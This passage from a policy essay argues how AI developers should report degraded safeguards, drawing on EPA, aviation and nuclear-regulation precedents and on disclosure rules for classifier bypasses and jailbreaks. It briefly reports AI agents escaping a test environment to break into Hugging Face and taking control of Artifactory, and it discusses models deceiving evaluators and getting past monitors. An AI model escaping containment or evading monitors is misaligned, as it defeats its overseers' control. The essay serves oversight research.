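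That result supports the worry about AI, but the model omits the best reason for AI developers to report a degraded safeguard, which is that one company's report can lead another to find the same flaw. The economists assume that every company makes a different product, to avoid the "distracting issue" of one company's disclosure affecting the others.

In the model, the choice of rule stops mattering under strict liability, where companies pay for all the harm they cause, however careful they were. Customers can then ignore the risk because they know they will be compensated. This result doesn't apply well to AI catastrophes, which could kill people who never bought the product or cause more damage than the developer can pay for.

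Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, are more optimistic about reporting. In their basic model, people will admit to a harmful act if the penalty for admitting it is no higher than the expected penalty for staying silent. If a concealed violation carries a fine of 100 and inspectors catch one in ten, a fine of 10 is low enough for people to confess. People are still just as reluctant to commit the act, and the government saves money because it doesn't have to investigate those who confess.

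But people in this model already know what they did. A developer with a silent safeguard failure doesn't know about it until someone looks, so a well-chosen penalty reduction for self-reporting may lead developers to report honestly without leading them to search for failures. The savings from self-reporting would also be small in AI, because a regulator could inspect all of the few frontier developers.

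Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, deal with the search itself. They find the usual remedies inadequate and suggest basing fines on how hard a company investigated. In the calculation above, the cost of 250 would apply only to a company that hadn't looked properly. This would suit AI developers fairly well, because their testing leaves records of which prompts they ran, how many hours they spent and which version they tested. But a regulator would have to judge the quality of the tests, or it would reward companies for running thousands of easy ones.

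### Polluters, pilots and power plants

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has tried leniency on a large scale. Since 1995, its Audit Policy has offered much smaller penalties to companies that voluntarily discover a violation, disclose it promptly, correct it and prevent a recurrence. The agency gives up the punitive part of the fine but may still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule.

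The policy did bring in reports, but mostly of minor violations. *Big field, small potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared the violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations tended to be less serious, and were more likely to concern a company's failure to file a report than its emissions. Companies may have been hiding serious violations, or their audits may have been better at finding missing paperwork.

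*Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had broken environmental laws without using it. Large companies used the policy more than small ones did. The study found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased its use, which doesn't fit well with the idea that companies look harder when they are more likely to be caught. But every company in the comparison was a known violator, and the study counted disclosures rather than searches. A company could have looked for violations and quietly fixed them without being counted among the 551 that used the policy.

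The AI companies are large and have plenty of lawyers, so they would probably use a similar policy, but they might use it mainly for late summaries and missing labels. Leniency should therefore come with a list of what companies must look for and report, such as a classifier that screened less traffic than the safety case claims.

Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting can help, despite the worry that it discourages searching. Wei and Heim cite research in which identity-theft complaints fell by 10.1 per cent on average after states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints fell by 13.1 per cent. The research shows that companies will use a badly drafted exemption to avoid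 reporting, but it measured only complaints, so it doesn't show whether they searched more or less for breaches.

Aviation's confidential reporting system, which NASA runs, is harder to copy. Pilots and controllers report events they have already witnessed, so the system depends on them being honest but doesn't require an airline to pay for a search for problems. Removing names also protects a pilot among thousands much better than it would protect one of five AI companies, whose model or test environment might be recognisable from the description. Wei and Heim add that the aviation regulator runs some of its other voluntary schemes with labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

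Legal protection seems to matter to individuals. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits, though the survey recorded their intentions rather than their actual reporting. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which would make it harder to work out later how long a safeguard had been broken.

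Nuclear regulation combines leniency with mandatory testing. For a minor violation, the NRC usually doesn't issue a formal citation if the plant enters the problem in its corrective action programme, restores compliance within a reasonable time and didn't break the rule wilfully. A plant that finds and promptly corrects a more serious violation can often avoid a fine. It must still file any required event report, and NRC inspectors can check whether it fixed the problem.

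This is the best model for AI, but the parts depend on each other. An AI regulator that copied the leniency without the tests and inspectors would have to take each company's word for how hard it had looked for weaknesses. Even under the full nuclear system, the staff at Davis-Besse failed for years to examine their reactor head properly.

### Which flaws found by red-teaming should count?

The nuclear rules require a report when certain safety systems start up, because this often means something has gone wrong. The rules exempt starts that are part of a planned test, so staff don't have to report starting an emergency generator to check that it works. If the test unexpectedly starts another of these systems, they must report that start because it wasn't part of the plan.

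An AI rule could treat red-teaming the same way. A tester who triggers a classifier 10,000 times, or gets a harmful answer out of a model under controlled conditions, would not have caused a reportable event. But the nuclear exception covers only the planned start of the equipment. If the generator fails its test, the plant has to consider the failure under the other reporting grounds. An AI rule would therefore also have to cover which of the flaws found by red-teamers must be reported, and the sensible criterion is whether anything relied on the safeguard while it was flawed.

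Suppose that three weeks before a model's release, a red team discovers that requests in a rare language get past the model's new classifier. Nobody relies on the classifier yet, so the company can fix it without a report. If the company releases the model without fixing the flaw, the exemption ends that day. If the same classifier already protects an older model, the flaw is in a live safeguard, and the company should immediately assess it under the ordinary thresholds.

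The duty to report shouldn't depend on where the test happens. A company might attack a private copy of its live system to avoid affecting customers. A flaw in the copy is probably also in the original, and an exemption for flaws found on a copy would let the company avoid reporting by moving all its testing there.

The exemption should also end once employees start using the model on company systems, even if the public can't use it yet. A test can go beyond its plan, as one did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The exemption would cover the agents' attacks on the benchmark's targets, but not their escape from the test environment.

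California's exception for deception staged in an evaluation is a reasonable way to treat the model's behaviour. But if the model also gets past a monitor that the company uses on its live agents, the company has found a weakness in a safeguard it relies on. A rule should exempt the staged deception but still count that weakness.

Continuous red-teaming of a live system is the hardest case, because there is no period before release in which to search freely for weaknesses. If companies had to report every successful attack promptly, the company with the best red team would have the most to report. The thresholds for misuse safeguards reduce this problem, because they allow companies to record most bypasses in a periodic log. Companies must still report serious bypasses promptly, even if their own staff found them.

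The log should also record how many hours were spent testing. Suppose one company finds 10 bypasses in 1,000 hours and another finds 1 in 50 hours. The first has ten times as many entries, but the second found bypasses at twice the rate. One bypass is too few to show that the second company's safeguards are worse, but a regulator that looked only at the totals would penalise the company that tested more.

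The exemption gives companies more reason to look for weaknesses before release. In the illustrative calculation, looking costs 2 before release, when no report is required, and 4 afterwards. A company might therefore test thoroughly before release and then stop, so the rule would also need to require retests of live safeguards.

### Should a report bring immunity?

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from penalties or lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. GovAI wants to try one for companies that report early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes both protection from liability and sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining a voluntary scheme and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith.

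As another incentive, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests letting companies satisfy some reporting requirements through verifiable testing before release. This directly rewards companies for looking for weaknesses. But it would be a poor substitute for reports about live safeguards, because a test done before release can't show that a classifier later stopped working.

The objection to safe harbours is that they can protect negligent companies. A company might know for six months that its classifier was broken, do nothing, and report it the day before a journalist published the story. If the report brought immunity, the company would have saved the cost of the repair without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) therefore treats liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the backstop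 for a framework of AI rules.

American states had a similar argument about environmental audits. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) recounts that several states made companies' confidential audit documents inadmissible as evidence and exempt from disclosure in lawsuits. Others proposed immunity for companies that reported and corrected their violations. Keeping these documents out of court may encourage audits, but it can leave an injured person without the best evidence of what the company knew.

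A narrower safe harbour could avoid most of this. It could reduce or waive the regulator's fine for a degraded safeguard if the company reported it on time, fixed it and hadn't ignored an earlier warning. People who were harmed could still sue, and a company that had skipped a required test wouldn't be protected. Companies would still worry that a report could help someone sue them, so it would encourage fewer reports than full immunity. That seems acceptable, because full immunity also weakens the reason to prevent harm. Keeping some reports confidential would further reduce what companies risk by reporting.

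### Employees who know about a hidden flaw

A company that has found a flaw can also fix it without reporting it. Suppose reporting costs the company 10, and concealment costs it 100 if discovered. With a 5 per cent chance of discovery, concealment costs 5 on average, so the company does better to conceal the flaw. If employees can safely tell the regulator and this raises the chance to 15 per cent, concealment costs 15 on average and the company does better to report.

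Protecting employees who report flaws doesn't by itself make a company look for them. It could even discourage the search, because a company that expects its staff to expose any flaw it hides may prefer not to find one. The protection therefore also has to cover staff who reveal that the company has stopped looking. California's law partly does this. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it protects any employee who reasonably believes that a large developer is breaking its own safety framework and tells the authorities. If the framework promises monthly tests of a classifier, an engineer who reports that nobody has run them since March should be protected.

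The gaps in the law's whistleblower protections are especially serious for red-teaming. LawAI points out that the law leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire for red-teaming and safety evaluations, and gives no protection to outside evaluation providers. These may be the people who find the flaw, and an outside firm that depends on a developer for access and future work has a reason to stay quiet. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the state's expert panel had recommended covering contractors and third parties.

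The fine for retaliating against an employee is also low, at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of the law. An employee who sues could also win damages, which may be a better deterrent. LawAI sees some strengths in the law, which requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, and brief the board every quarter.

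Companies can also use employment contracts to keep people quiet. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that a broad nondisclosure agreement can neutralise a whistleblower law unless the law makes such agreements unenforceable. If there is a duty to report degraded safeguards, this protection should cover contractors and outside testers as well as employees. It should also apply to a report made to the regulator even if the flaw turns out to fall below the reporting threshold.

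## Who should be allowed to read the reports?

Anyone should be able to read about a safeguard failure that the developer has fixed, except for details that would help someone attack a system still in use. The NRC follows roughly this approach for equipment faults at nuclear plants. It is much more secretive about the plants' defences against attackers, and critics say this has protected badly run plants as well as the public. AI regulators would face this problem more often, because many AI safeguards exist to stop attackers.

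### Public faults and protected defences

Licensee event reports are generally public. Anyone can search the NRC's database, *U.S. Nuclear Plant Licensee Event Reports*, by plant, type of event or keyword. The records go back to January 1980, according to *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #3*, in which the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a frequent critic of the NRC, teaches activists to use the database. An engineer can look up how another plant's generators failed, and a neighbour can check how often the local plant has had the same problem.

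Details of a nuclear plant's defences are Safeguards Information. Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to prohibit their unauthorised disclosure, and 10 CFR 73.21 to 73.23 contain the rules. For power reactors, the text at FindLaw covers security plans, alarm layouts, patrol routes and the arrival times of outside forces. It also covers any uncorrected security weakness.

To see this information, a person normally needs an FBI criminal records check, a background check and a "need to know", so even a trustworthy person can't read a document without a reason to. If a campaign group in a licensing hearing asks for part of a plant's security plan, whoever wrote the plan decides whether the group needs it. If the NRC's staff also have a copy, they decide instead. The official presiding over the hearing settles any dispute.

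Safeguards Information isn't classified, so its readers don't need a government security clearance. The NRC's *Information Security* explains that classified information does require one, and eCFR defines the need to know it as a need connected with an authorised government function. These rules for classified information would be a poor fit for AI, because the person who most needs a report may be an engineer at another company.

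The handling rules are still strict. People must keep Safeguards Information in locked containers, mail it in two sealed envelopes and process it on computers that are not connected to an open network. In June 2026 the NRC called the electronic rules "very restrictive" and proposed letting people view the information on networked computers with suitable security.

The NRC can withhold a company's trade secrets to protect its business, but the company may still publish them. The company must keep its guards' patrol routes secret, because that secrecy protects the public. Anyone else who acquires the information has the same duty, according to eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information*.

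### What the NRC stopped publishing after 2001

Before the attacks of September 2001, the NRC published almost everything about its security inspections except Safeguards Information. The NRC's *Possible Improvements to the Level of Openness and Transparency of Information* (2008) describes how this changed. In 2002 the agency decided to withhold information that would give a terrorist a clear and significant benefit. The commissioners later widened this to information that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to terrorists, a test so broad that a road map could arguably meet it. In August 2004 the NRC withdrew public access to all its security inspection results for reactors.

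The NRC's staff soon wanted to release more. Reyes (2006), in *Public Disclosure Options Within the Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process*, gave the commissioners several options. The most cautious new one was to issue a letter for each inspection, stating that the NRC "neither confirms nor denies" finding any deficiencies. Reyes, the agency's senior staff official, preferred letters that disclosed whether inspectors had found deficiencies and, if so, in what general area. The NRC would withhold a letter if a plant had only a temporary remedy for a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

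The commissioners approved the release of cover letters in April 2006. The NRC's *Inspection Reports for Operating Power Reactors*, last reviewed in June 2025, still contained only the letters, without details of the findings.

Reyes also quotes the NRC's reason for keeping even corrected weaknesses secret, which is that another plant may have the same weakness without its operators knowing. This is a difficulty for any reporting scheme, because a report is most useful to both other companies and attackers when those companies share the flaw.

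UCS (2008) accepted that the NRC had to publish less after 2001, but argued that it had gone too far and that the secrecy shielded poor performers from investors, who notice bad safety ratings. The NRC's public summary reported 10 findings from 66 mock attacks over three years but gave no yearly figures, so readers couldn't tell whether security was getting better or worse. When the NRC asked plant owners the same five questions about inattentive guards, UCS noted, Exelon made its whole response public and the Tennessee Valley Authority made none public, so at least one of them had probably misjudged what was sensitive.

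The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, complained that the NRC's annual summary didn't name the plants. POGO (2008) reports that after films of guards asleep at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania became public, another licensee told his staff to watch for inattentive guards "because we don't want a Peach Bottom here". This is one anecdote from a group that campaigns for openness, but Reyes also expected that publishing more would give plants an extra incentive to improve.

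The secrecy also extended beyond security. UCS's *Senseless Deprivation* reports that the group learned in 2014 that for ten years the NRC had been withholding documents about fire protection and emergency planning. Members of the public could ask for a document but had no way of knowing it existed.

UCS pointed to a better approach in a notice the NRC published in 2002 about a serious security finding at the Vermont Yankee plant. The notice referred to "response strategy weaknesses" and said that an NRC specialist had confirmed the plant's compensatory measures. Readers could tell that the plant had a serious problem, but not how to exploit it.

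### One AI report in two versions

Reports of some AI failures would be easy to publish. If a misuse classifier was off for two days and now works, an attacker can't go back and use the gap, so the report can give the dates, the cause and the safeguards that remained. A report of a working bypass that also defeats other companies' models would be hard to publish, because revealing the method would put all of them at risk.

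UCS argued that if a plant has properly compensated for a weakness, the NRC can safely disclose it, and that any reluctance to do so implies the compensation is inadequate. This argument is fair for a broken lock with a guard beside it, but weaker for jailbreaks, because a patch may not block close variations of the same attack.

Many reports will contain both kinds of information. Suppose a developer updates its classifier for biological weapons requests on 10 January. On 3 March an outside tester finds that the new version misses many requests it should block, and the developer installs a tested repair on 6 March. Other companies' classifiers may have the same flaw. The table shows how the developer could report this case.

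| Item | Public version, released on 6 March | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | A classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons | Its exact version and the model it was built on |
| Period | 10 January to 6 March, 55 days; found on 3 March | The time of each software change |
| Loss of protection | Well below the level the safety case relied on | The measured miss rate for each kind of request |
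| Discovery | An outside tester found the fault | The tester's name, access and hours of work |
| Cause | An update that the developer had not tested thoroughly enough | The kind of request that got through, with examples in a separate file |
| Remaining safeguards | Safety training and account monitoring still worked | How many of the missed requests each one caught |
| Known misuse | None in the last 30 days of records; the developer had deleted earlier ones | The accounts that staff reviewed |
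| Repair | A new version, which the tester has checked | Any variations that still get through |
| Other companies | Withheld for security; the regulator will review this by 4 June | Which developers may have the same flaw, and whether they have fixed it |

The public version states that the developer can't account for the first weeks of the failure. This embarrasses the company but doesn't help an attacker, so there is no security reason to hide it. If the repair had not worked, the regulator should have delayed the public version, because attackers would know where to try from the safeguard's name alone.

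Each reader of the restricted version would get only the parts they need to know. Another developer needs to know the kind of request and the underlying model to test its own classifier, but it doesn't need a competitor's customer accounts. The examples are the most dangerous part, so perhaps only the people who test the repairs should have them.

The regulator would also have to compare each new public version with earlier ones. According to the nuclear rules, documents that look harmless individually can reveal Safeguards Information in combination. If one report names a classifier's underlying model and another describes a weakness shared by classifiers built on that model, a reader can infer that the first classifier has that weakness.

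### Who can read reports under current law?

The text of California's SB 53 at CounselStack instead exempts every critical safety incident report from the state's public records law, even if the developer has fixed the fault and the report contains nothing an attacker could use. The state may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The list doesn't include other developers, who may have the same flaw.

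The exemption is also weaker than the protection for Safeguards Information. It lets the state refuse a request for a report, but it doesn't forbid someone who obtains the report from passing it on. Under SB 53, only state staff with a specific need to know can access companies' assessments of risk from internal use, but the law has no equivalent limit for incident reports, which could contain a working bypass.

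The public will get an annual summary instead. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Each summary must be anonymised and aggregated, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because there are so few developers and the definition of an incident is so narrow, the summary may contain little more than a small count of incidents.

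The NRC's totals for 2006 were at least large enough to be informative. In a letter to Congress, the NRC reported 298 security inspections and 73 findings, of which it rated 67 as having very low significance and 6 as low to moderate. It sent the sensitive version separately. California's summary, by contrast, does not have to include how much testing the companies did.

SB 53 has a better rule for the safety frameworks that developers publish. A developer may redact them for similar reasons, but it must describe, as far as security allows, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the full text for five years. Public incident reports could follow the same rule. The developer should also state whether it made each redaction for commercial or security reasons. Otherwise, it could call an embarrassing miss rate a trade secret and present the redaction as a safety measure.

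Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. It leaves them free to exchange information and issue warnings, so the AI Office could alert other developers to a shared flaw. But GovAI found that nothing requires the office to share lessons routinely.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum can also warn each other directly under their voluntary agreement, which is probably faster than waiting for a government. But a company outside the Forum depends on someone choosing to tell it. A regulator that received the restricted reports could warn every affected company.

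Someone independent should check what the regulator withholds. UCS suggested a temporary panel for the NRC, with members from public interest groups, state government, the press, Congress and the industry, who would be cleared to read the secret versions. The panel would report whether the agency had good reasons for its redactions and whether its public accounts were fair. An AI regulator could have such a panel from the start, before it gets into the habit of withholding information.

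### When the flaw can't be fixed

Software companies have long dealt with the problem of when to publish a flaw. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes the details later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, generally gives the maker 90 days to fix one. If the maker meets the deadline, the team usually waits 30 days after the fix before publishing, so that users can install it. The deadline pressures the maker to act, because the team will publish the details even if the maker does nothing.

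This suits ordinary software flaws in agent containment. When OpenAI's agents took control of Artifactory in July, for instance, OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker, which could repair it for other customers too.

It is harder to decide who should read about a jailbreak that nobody can fully fix. The nearest precedent is Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that researchers reported to chip makers in mid-2017. The companies worked privately on updates until the news broke in January 2018, several days before the planned date. The updates reduced the danger but couldn't fully fix Spectre in chips already in use. The researchers still published the details, which helped other experts study the problem.

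Exploiting Spectre takes considerable skill, though, whereas a novice can copy a jailbreak in minutes. A better rule would therefore set a firm date for disclosing that the weakness exists and how much protection it removes, but withhold the working method for as long as it threatens a system in use. The rule could require the regulator to renew this secrecy every 90 days and give reasons, so that it doesn't become permanent by default. Safeguards Information already has one automatic limit like this. The schedules of certain nuclear shipments lose their protection 10 days after the last shipment in a series.

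If a model's weights are already public, a complete fix will never arrive, so disclosure shouldn't wait for one. Secrecy would do little to stop a determined attacker, who can retrain the model anyway. It would most hurt companies that have built the model into a product and still trust its safety training. They need to know quickly that this training is weaker than the publisher claimed, so they can add their own classifier or change models. The exact attack method should stay restricted only if it also works against models whose developers can still defend them.
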